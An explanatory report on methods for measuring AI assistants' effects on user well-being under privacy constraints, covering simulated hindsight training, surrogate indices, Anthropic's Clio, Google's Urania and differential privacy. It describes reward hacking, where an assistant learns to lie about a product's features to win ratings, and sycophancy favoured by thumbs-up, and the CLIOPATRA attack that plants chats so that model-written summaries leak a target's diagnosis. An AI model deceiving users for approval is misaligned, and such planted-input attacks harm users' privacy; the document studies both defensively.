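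Medical researchers have used dynamic consent for years, mostly in studies that keep people's samples for a long time, but it works only if people use it. In an Australian test reported in *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, 75% of the participants who had agreed to receive the platform logged on, so a quarter never saw their options there. Permissions for an assistant should therefore expire unless people renew them. The developer should also tell people plainly that withdrawing can't undo training already done on their answers.

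Consent is harder to trust when the person giving it is distressed or depends on the assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, measured attachment with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available." Someone who strongly agrees may accept any terms if she thinks she could lose access by refusing. If the assistant itself asks for consent during a comforting conversation, she may also say yes to please it.

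A developer could watch for signs of distress and avoid asking a user to take part at those moments, but it would then be monitoring her mental state before she had agreed to anything. It would be simpler to ask on a separate page at a fixed time, such as Wednesday at noon, whatever she has been talking about. The developer should state on the page that refusing won't affect the service, and her agreement should take effect only if she confirms it a few days later. This won't help someone who is distressed all week, but a researcher outside the company could explain the study to her in person. *‘CTRL’* describes a similar practice at Australian Genomics, which tells participants about its consent platform at a face-to-face appointment.

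If the developer excludes everyone in distress, which would be easier, it will learn nothing about the people its assistant could harm most. If it includes them, some will report feeling terrible, and a server that immediately merges each answer into a running total can't alert anyone. Volunteers need to know beforehand that nobody reads their answers as they come in. The phone can still show a crisis line after a very low score, without telling the developer that it did.

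## Simulated hindsight: training on predicted outcomes instead of real ones

Even the sampling scheme that collects the least data asks real people about their well-being. A developer could avoid this by having a model predict the consequences of a reply and training the assistant on the prediction. Researchers at Princeton University introduced one such method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in 2025. In their experiments, the training used no data from an assistant's users.

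### How the method works

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of RLHF. The person rating a reply has to guess how things will turn out, and the reply can influence that guess. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a cheap television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be happy with it and rates the reply highly, so training rewards the lie.

In their main experiment, the assistant sees a table with the price and eight features of three products. A larger language model plays a customer who can't see the features but needs one of them, such as 8K resolution. The customer questions the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, then reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. After learning the outcomes, the simulated customer compares two such visits, to different stores, and chooses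 the one with better service. The researchers train the assistant on these choices as in ordinary RLHF.

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U$ how well things turn out. The two kinds of feedback then aim at different quantities:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P^W}[U(s,z)]$$

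Here $b$ is what the customer believes about the products after talking to the assistant, and $P^W$ is what the world model predicts. A false claim about the resolution changes $b$, which raises the value on the left, but it doesn't change $P^W$ because the researchers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may still be wrong about a television, but the assistant can't exploit the mistake.

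### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues generated 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. They scored each result as −1 if the customer bought something that lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

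In the shopping task, the assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. Simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the world model with the assistant's own, much smaller model, the true score was still 0.12, so even a fairly crude simulator removed most of the harm.

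They then recruited 200 people, each of whom used one of two assistants in a shopping scenario and rated it before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
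| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so thumbs-up ratings could not have distinguished them. The study is good evidence that learning the outcome changes which assistant people prefer. But the participants chose from a short menu of questions, read replies generated in advance and typically finished in five minutes.

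The researchers also checked the simulated customer against real people. In all ten scenarios they tested, it preferred the same store as most of the 30 participants. Ten scenarios is a small sample. Most people would also agree on whether a television has the resolution they asked for, but they would agree much less on whether Anna is better off.

### From a television to three months of someone's life

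In the shopping task, a table contains the fact that decides the outcome before the conversation starts. Anna's case has no such table, so a simulator would have to guess what her partner will say if she talks to him and how she will feel about it in April.

A more serious problem is that the assistant's reply may change Anna herself, whereas a reply to a shopper can change which television they buy but not the television's resolution. To predict whether reassurance will calm Anna or make her more dependent, the simulator needs the reassurance as input. The assistant can then influence the prediction again, and training will favour any reply that makes the simulator predict too good an outcome. This removes most of the protection that makes the method work for shopping.

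Time adds another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that a simulation which stops after $N$ steps misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ is the range of possible rewards at each step and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. For a purchase, the first step settles most of the matter. But if each week of Anna's life counts only 1% less than the week before, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and simulating twelve weeks reduces the maximum error by just 11%. The real error may be much smaller, but the theorem gives little assurance of it.

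Existing simulators of people are unreliable over long periods. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most cover only a few sessions, and longer simulations drift into unrealistic situations. Simulated people based on demographic profiles can reproduce stereotypes, and they can't reveal a kind of harm that is missing from the model's training data. Long-term dependence on AI assistants is recent, so that data may contain little about its harms.

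Simulation has one advantage over real outcome data, provided there is reason to believe the simulator. It can play out what would have happened after different replies. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which their assistant recommended a $950 dishwasher and left out a $770 one that also met the requirement. The customer saw only the result of her own purchase, so she had no reason to complain. Anna's real record is limited in the same way, because it contains the three months she had but not the three months she would have had after a different reply.

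### What simulated users can test

Simulated people are more useful for testing an assistant's behaviour than for predicting anyone's life. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, used them to study how an assistant with a memory supports someone after a mental health crisis. They had a language model condense the chat histories of 22 volunteers, each covering at least six months, into profiles. They then varied each person's tone and knowledge of health to create 1,584 simulated users. Each talked to the assistant for 60 sessions, and in two of the three conditions the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through.

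With three kinds of crisis and three conditions, this made 14,256 simulations. Language models then labelled the assistant's advice using criteria developed with three mental health professionals. About 7.4% of the advice after a crisis came too early for the user's state, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches. The assistant might, for example, suggest long-term plans to someone who was still struggling. Openly unhelpful behaviour appeared in about 2% of sessions, but omissions were far more common. When the user did not bring up the crisis again, 59% of sessions about suicidal thoughts and 83% of those about anxiety lacked support that the clinicians expected. Most often, the assistant did not follow up or plan next steps.

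Nobody had to go through a crisis to reveal these failures. A developer could build a simulated user who asks about her partner every Sunday and check whether the assistant has detected the pattern by the fifth week.

Min and colleagues warn that simulation is much better for auditing what an AI system would do than what a person would do. They measured no well-being outcomes, and their design could not have produced any. When simulated users returned to the crisis, the software chose at random whether they were recovering (a 50% chance), stalled, ambivalent or hiding their distress, regardless of what the assistant had said. Reviewers judged the simulated and real messages equally faithful to the profiles (88% in both cases), but this shows only that the simulated users wrote convincingly.

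The large number of simulations also makes it easy to overlook that they represent only 22 volunteers. Those volunteers gave up a great deal of privacy, as the median history contained 364 sessions. Min and colleagues removed identifying details but acknowledge that the histories may still identify someone and that a simulated profile may preserve recognisable parts of a volunteer's life.

### Predicting the long term from the short term

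A developer who wants predictions based on real lives can borrow a method from economics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine data on two groups of people. Researchers randomly assign a treatment to one group and record only its short-term results. For the other group, they know the short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not who received the treatment. They use the second group to learn a prediction, the surrogate index:

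$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

$Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ the short-term measures and $X$ facts about people before the treatment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people. In the simplest case, the researcher multiplies the treatment's effect on each short-term measure by that measure's weight in the prediction and adds up the results.

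The method makes two assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee. The first, which statisticians call surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The second is that the same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome in both groups.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, using data from three other places, predicted a rise of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early employment gains would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. The index also had a 35% smaller standard error than the direct estimate, because it excludes later fluctuations unrelated to the programme.

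For an assistant, suppose that a point of extra mood after one week predicts 0.3 points of extra well-being after three months, a point of extra dependence predicts 0.4 points less, and the two are unrelated. A developer tests one version that gives clearer practical advice and another that reassures people more:

| | Clearer advice | More reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on mood after one week | +0.5 | +0.5 |
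| Effect on dependence after one week | 0 | +0.1 |
| Effect on dependence after three months | 0 | +0.8 |
| Predicted effect on well-being, from mood alone | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Predicted effect on well-being, from mood and dependence | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Real effect on well-being after three months | +0.15 | −0.17 |

The prediction is right for clearer advice, which helps only by improving the first week. The reassuring version makes people slightly more dependent each week. By the third month, that dependence subtracts 0.32 points, more than the 0.15 gained from better mood. Measuring dependence early helps a little, but the prediction for the reassuring version still has the wrong sign.

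The panel's own data can also mislead the developer. If Anna's partner is kind, she will probably feel better both this week and in three months, so the data will exaggerate how much feeling better this week contributes to feeling better later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden causes like this can make a harmful change look beneficial, a problem statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

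Such reversals seem to be uncommon in the technology industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most did not consider reversals a widespread problem, and in 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, they were more active after a month and less active after two years. Such exceptions are worrying for a well-being objective because reassurance that feels good but solves nothing is more like clickbait than like a typical Netflix experiment. These companies also measured how much people used their products, so an assistant that gave such reassurance might never have looked bad to them.

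### A small panel and a predictor

The two methods suggest a design in which only volunteers report how their lives are going. The developer randomly assigns them to different versions of the assistant, collects their conversations, and asks how they are doing after one week and after three months. It trains a predictor on these records and checks, in a separate experiment, that the predicted difference between two versions matches the actual difference. It then uses the predictor without following up with anyone else.

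The panel can't be very small. Athey and colleagues show that researchers can't test the surrogacy assumption unless they observe the treatment, the short-term results and the long-term outcome in the same people. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies can't validate an index without some long experiments, and that learning one entirely from experiments takes at least one experiment per component. An index of mood and dependence would need at least two. If each experiment must detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the panel needs about 25,000 people in total and costs roughly $2.5 million at $100 per person.

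If the predictor reduced the standard error in later evaluations by 35%, as in the job-training study, a developer would need about 2,650 people per version instead of 6,280, and could ask them after one week instead of three months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that this precision can be deceptive, because the margin of error doesn't include the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

During training, the predictor would score conversations between the assistant and simulated users, much as a reward model does in RLHF. Ordinary users would contribute no data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence that training on predicted outcomes can work. It tested rules for deciding how to treat customers. A rule trained on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. A rule trained on predicted 18-month revenue performed about as well as one trained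 on actual 18-month revenue, although the paper notes that this comparison had little statistical power.

But a language model, which can write anything, has far more ways to exploit a flawed prediction than a rule that chooses how to treat customers. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that is built on data from honest advertisements, where clicks lead to purchases, and then overrates clickbait. Training an assistant on such an index amounts to searching for replies that the index overrates in the same way. The developer would therefore have to test each new version on fresh volunteers for the full three months. Sigerson and colleagues also report that an index goes out of date as products change, so the developer would need a permanent panel of volunteers.

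This design is a good way to evaluate an assistant and a plausible but unproven way to train one. It does little to personalise an assistant, because we can't tell from an average across volunteers whether reassurance helps Anna in particular.

### Whether prediction is surveillance

The privacy benefit depends on the developer running the predictor only on volunteers and simulated users. As with a value model, the developer could instead run it on everyone's stored chats. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to use such estimates in training, and to adjust the assistant in real time when they detect unsafe behaviour. This is meant to protect people, but it requires estimating the mental state of everyone the system covers.

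Scoring a conversation is arguably not surveillance if the company collects nothing new, no employee reads anything, and a program uses the score once and deletes it within a second. This argument fails if the company attaches the score to Anna's account, where European law may treat it as health data.

A user can give a guarded answer to a questionnaire, but they can't correct an inference they don't know about. Predictions about individuals will also often be wrong. Suppose 5% of a million users are becoming dependent, and a predictor detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag 40,000 people correctly and 95,000 incorrectly. Some of these errors cancel out when a developer compares averages for two versions of the assistant, but others don't. For example, a version that invites people to talk about their feelings may make them sound more distressed in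 writing even if they are doing better.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users authorise in pursuit of their own goals from goals that someone else sets for them. By that standard, scoring every user's mood to steer them towards a developer's idea of well-being is wrong even if the predictions are accurate and no employee sees them. If Anna wants an assistant that detects her bad weeks, the predictor could run on her phone and show its estimates only to her, so that she can correct them or turn the predictor off.

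## Clio: studying conversations only in aggregate

A developer can also study users' chats without scoring individuals. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool that groups conversations with its assistant, Claude, and shows analysts only a description and size for each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the original system, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

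Suppose one of Anna's Sunday conversations is in a random sample of a million. A small language model answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as what the user wants, and ordinary code counts things like the number of messages. Anthropic calls these answers facets. Anthropic prompts the model to leave out names and other private details, so Anna's chat might become "the user asks whether her partner is losing interest".

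A second model converts that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then groups conversations with similar embeddings. Anna's chat would probably be in a group with others about relationship doubts.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the one-sentence summaries and, for contrast, some from neighbouring groups. It then writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model rates each description from 1 (could identify one person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information. Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations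 costs about $49.

Clio limits what analysts and outside readers learn about Anna, but Anthropic still stores the original conversations on its servers.

### Accuracy and privacy in Anthropic's tests

To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. Staff also checked 200 real conversations against their summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long chats on several topics, where the summary left something out.

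All these figures concern what people talked about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they don't apply to questions about a user's emotional state, which the original tests did not cover. Anyone using Clio to study well-being therefore has to validate its answers to those questions separately.

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditing model on 5,000 real conversations at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. But language models both remove the private details and check that they are gone, so they may miss the same ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

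### An attack on a copy of Clio

These tests show that private details did not get through on particular data, but not that extracting them is impossible. Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and anyone with a Claude account can write text that those models will read. Tamkin and colleagues say that a formal privacy guarantee is difficult to apply because Clio's descriptions are so rich.

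In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness in their own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical chats with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted the diagnosis. The attacker planted chats designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the models include the diagnosis in the group's description.

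When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker got the diagnosis right for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. A cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly matched the target, did so for 17% of targets and was right every time. In a sample of 100,000 chats, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms answered for only 2% of targets, again without a mistake. Across four model families, the auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a diagnosis and gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

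In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each, and gave them only the aggregated results. Before publishing those results, it asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The team identified nobody in the two weeks it had. Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant chats, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance, and the chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could know the question and dates.

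The attack probably poses little danger to Anna in a single study drawn from millions of chats, because planting the right chats is hard. If someone succeeds, though, the experiment gives no reason to rely on the auditor. A well-being objective also requires following the same people over time, which could make them easier to identify. Anthropic argues that combining studies reveals little at present because each draws a fresh random sample from a different period, and says it would reconsider this if it supported longitudinal research.

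### Urania: a similar system with a formal guarantee

In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google rebuilt Clio's pipeline with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one conversation can change what the system publishes.

| Step | Clio | Urania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping chats | Ordinary k-means | A version of k-means that adds random noise |
| Discarding small groups | Compares each group's exact size with a minimum | Compares a noisy size with a minimum |
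| Describing groups | A model reads summaries of individual chats | A model reads only the group's most common keywords, chosen from noisy counts |
| Preventing leaks | Instructions to models, and an audit | The noise, and a limit of five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200 |

The model that writes Urania's descriptions is given only keywords, not a summary of Anna's chat, so it can't reveal anything beyond those keywords. The guarantee therefore holds even if a language model doesn't follow its instructions. Each noisy step uses part of the privacy budget, and a smaller total means stronger protection. The total is about 5 in the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested and about 17 in the loosest.

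Urania's privacy protections make its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio that they wrote because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. Urania covered 72% of the simplified version's topics in the loosest setting and only 8% in the strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the chat under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

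A language model acting as judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this is weak reassurance because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately. For research on well-being, the loss of topics matters more than the style of the descriptions, because serious distress appears in a small share of chats and small topics are the easiest to lose.

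The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. If a sample included all 36 of Anna's conversations from twelve weeks, their combined privacy budget would be 180 even in the strictest setting, which is practically no guarantee. Protecting everything one person writes would take much more noise or much more data.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested their attack on Urania, using deliberately weak guarantees with privacy budgets of 25 and 50. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so he had some interest in Urania doing well, but the results also show that a formal guarantee with a large budget can leave people exposed.

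Google now uses the method on real chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to create and edit images with Gemini. Other researchers are developing alternatives, and *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer method with Urania and several others that offer formal guarantees.

### What aggregate studies have found about well-being

In 2025, Anthropic used Clio to study emotional conversations, starting from about 4.5 million chats. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), 2.9% of interactions were emotional, a category that includes counselling, coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up 0.5%.

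Anthropic found that Claude resisted what users asked for in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling chats, usually for safety reasons. Users' language also tended to become more positive during a conversation, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. This doesn't follow, because Anna's relief at the end of each Sunday's chat would count as an improvement no matter how she fared afterwards. Anthropic told Axios that the results were preliminary and that expressed sentiment is a limited measure.

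In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for chats that could weaken a user's agency, which is closer to lasting harm. They used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They considered three ways this could happen: the user might come to believe something false, hand moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions. One model screened out irrelevant chats, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each.

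Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. A service with 100 million conversations a day would see about 76,000 of the first and 300,000 of the second at those rates. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of chats about software.

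The strong model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because if the model rates a chat "moderate" that a human would rate "mild", the rating passes the test but the chat still counts toward the 8%. The figures are more useful for seeing where problems concentrate than for estimating exact rates.

In a separate set of chats that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Earlier experiments had found that paid participants preferred sycophantic models, and this result suggests that a similar preference also exists in ordinary use.

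In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the figures and converts them into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's chats | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
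| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI calls these rough estimates, and one person can appear in more than one row. The estimates count users, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also says that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. This figure measures ChatGPT's behavior, so it doesn't show whether users fared better.

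### Distress in a chat and what happened afterwards

A weekly share can't show whether the same people are in trouble each week. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal thoughts every week, the total over a year could be 1.2 million people who show them all year or as many as 62 million who each show them for one week. These possibilities call for very different responses, and telling them apart requires linking each person's conversations from week to week. OpenAI did this for the heavy voice users in its study with MIT, but still could not tell why someone's conversations had changed.

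Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They found that in 0.048% of conversations the user had acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% the user regretted something the assistant had led them to do. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then told Claude it did not sound like them. These rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message often has no reason to return to the same chat to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had nothing to report.

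If Anna starts a new chat every Sunday for twelve weeks, Clio treats the chats as if they came from twelve unrelated people. Anthropic could learn from Clio that many users ask whether a partner still loves them and that Claude usually reassures them, but not whether the reassurance helped.

Reading only summaries also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how outside researchers first tested their questions on public chats, yet some questions still produced misleading categories on real Claude chats. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them. Oxford's early results link Claude's warmth to users' positive feelings within a conversation, but Claude may reply more warmly to users who are already cheerful.

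A developer could get some of the missing information by adding Clio to a simple randomised evaluation of two versions of an assistant. Clio would show what each version's users talk about, without linking anyone's chats to their survey answers. The developer might find, for example, that the version that gives less reassurance also has happier users. That wouldn't show whether the reassurance caused the difference, and the method would provide no individual records for training or personalising.

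Anthropic has taken a small step towards linking volunteers' data. The privacy terms for Anthropic Interviewer, a research tool in which Claude interviews people, allow Anthropic to combine a participant's answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude use, and to compare the answers of people who take part in more than one study. If Claude asked about well-being in these interviews, the repeated answers would be outcome data.

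### From counting distress to acting on it

A classifier that counts distressed users can also identify them. Anthropic already uses Clio both to study conversations in aggregate and to find individual accounts. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. It has found and banned networks of automated accounts this way. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

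OpenAI acts on signs of distress during the conversation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began sending some chats that showed acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it replies. It also announced stronger protections for teenagers and an option to add trusted contacts. Switching models affects only the reply, and nobody else has to know. An alert to a teenager's parents is much more intrusive, because the company has to know whose account it is and who the parents are, and it tells them something about the teenager's mental state.

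Errors matter more too. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal thoughts in a given week, which matches OpenAI's estimate, and a classifier detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly. A researcher who knows both error rates can still recover the true share from the 11,335 flags:

$$\frac{0.011335 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 0.0015$$

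This correction can't be made for one person. If the company alerted a parent for every flag, 88% of the alerts would be false, even though the same classifier produced an accurate estimate for the population.

The case for intervening is still strong. An estimate of 1.2 million people a week doesn't help any of them, and a suicidal teenager may have told only the assistant. The assistant's own training isn't a sufficient safeguard, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where its protections can fall short. A separate classifier could catch emergencies the assistant has missed. Missing one can lead to a death, so many false alarms are acceptable if each does little harm.

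The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Showing a crisis line to 9,985 people who don't need it is a minor nuisance, but telling 9,985 families that a child may be suicidal is much worse. It is especially harmful if the child was writing about abuse at home or a sexuality the parents would not accept. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the assistant, which would leave them with less help and make the company's estimates less accurate.

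A company should therefore require much stronger evidence to send an alert than to suggest a crisis line. A trained person could review the relevant messages first, which would remove many false alarms, but a stranger would then read some of a teenager's most private writing. The alert can say that the teenager may need help without including the conversation. Teenagers should know about the alerts before they start using the assistant, and the company should not use the flags for advertising or training.

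## Training on private preferences with differential privacy

Urania uses differential privacy to limit how much one conversation can change a published list of topics. The same method can also protect the data behind an average well-being score or a model trained on people's preferences. In each case the developer adds random noise, and the loss of quality depends on how often the developer uses the data and how much of each person's data it protects.

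### What epsilon and delta mean

Suppose a developer computes something from a set of records $D$ and publishes the result. Let $D'$ be the same set with one person's data changed. The computation $M$, which includes some randomness, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

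Changing Anna's data can therefore make a result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. This holds even against someone who knows every other record in the set. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, work out what this means for an observer's beliefs when $\delta$ is zero: seeing the result can multiply the odds of a suspicion by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose Anna's employer thinks there is a 10% chance that she reported feeling lonely:

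| Epsilon | Largest possible change in the odds | The 10% suspicion could rise to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. But at an epsilon of 8, which many of the experiments below use, the formula alone guarantees very little privacy.

Delta is roughly the probability that the protection fails altogether. A developer with $n$ records could publish one complete record, chosen at random, and still satisfy the definition with $\delta = 1/n$. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers therefore usually set delta well below $1/n$.

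### One record or everything a person contributed

The formula doesn't define what counts as one person's data. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) points out that most research protects single examples. For an assistant, an example might be one conversation. User-level protection instead covers everything a person contributed.

The difference is large when some people contribute much more than others. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models on emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails, and one sender had written 5,049. By the simplest rule, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for each record weakens to $k\varepsilon$ for someone with $k$ records, so the sender of 5,049 emails would have had practically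 no protection.

Outcome data makes record-level protection even less suitable. If Anna has had 36 conversations about her partner, removing one leaves 35 containing much the same information, and her final score reflects them all. A developer could truthfully guarantee that no single conversation affects the model much, yet the model could still reveal how those three months went for her. A well-being objective therefore needs user-level protection, which Google has already given to some models for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

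### One average is cheap, but weekly tracking is not

Evaluation is the easiest case. Suppose a developer wants to publish the average of 6,280 answers on a scale from 0 to 10, the number it needs for each version of an assistant. If Anna changed her answer from 0 to 10, the average would move by 10/6,280. The developer can hide a change of this size with Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. The scale of the noise is

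$$b = \frac{10}{6{,}280 \times \varepsilon}$$

or about 0.0016 when epsilon is 1. The average already has a sampling error of about 0.025, because a different 6,280 people would have given slightly different answers (assuming a standard deviation of 2 points). The noise is far smaller than that, so the private average is practically as good as the exact one.

Now suppose the developer asks the same people every week for a year and publishes 52 averages. Under simple composition, the epsilons of the releases add up. To keep the total at 1, the developer can give each average an epsilon of only 1/52, which raises the scale of the noise to about 0.083. In any one week, this noise would usually hide the difference of about 0.1 points that the developer is looking for between two versions.

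Simple composition is too pessimistic, though. It assumes that every release reveals as much as it possibly could, and all in the same direction. In fact the random noise sometimes points towards the truth about Anna and sometimes away from it, so over many releases the total loss of privacy grows roughly with the square root of their number. To take advantage of this, the developer has to accept a small delta, and it usually adds noise from a normal distribution instead. The table compares the two methods for a total epsilon of 1 and, for tighter accounting, a delta of one in a million. It gives the noise as a standard deviation, which for Laplace noise is 1.41 times the scale:

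| Averages published in a year | Noise with simple composition | Noise with tighter accounting | Sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 52 | 0.117 | 0.048 | 0.025 |

Tighter accounting cuts the weekly noise by more than half, but the noise is still nearly twice the sampling error. A developer that only wants to compare two versions after three months can use quarterly averages, where protecting participants adds almost no error under either accounting method.

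A large company could also reduce the error by including more people. Privacy noise shrinks in proportion to the number of participants, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root. With ten times as many people, the weekly noise under tighter accounting would fall to 0.005 and the sampling error to 0.008. The developer could also ask different people each week, so that each person's data would enter only one average and every average could use the full epsilon of 1. But the developer would no longer see how the same people change, which is the reason for collecting longitudinal data.

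### Adding the noise on each phone

With local differential privacy, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for monitoring distress, Anna's phone adds the noise to her answer before the company sees it. The noise must hide her whole answer, rather than her small effect on an average. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a scale of 10, so a score of 4 might arrive as 15 or −3.

Averaging 6,280 answers still leaves about 0.18 points of noise, 79 times as much as when the company adds the noise. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two versions would take about 320,000 people per version. More efficient kinds of noise could reduce that to about 180,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but an academic panel could not.

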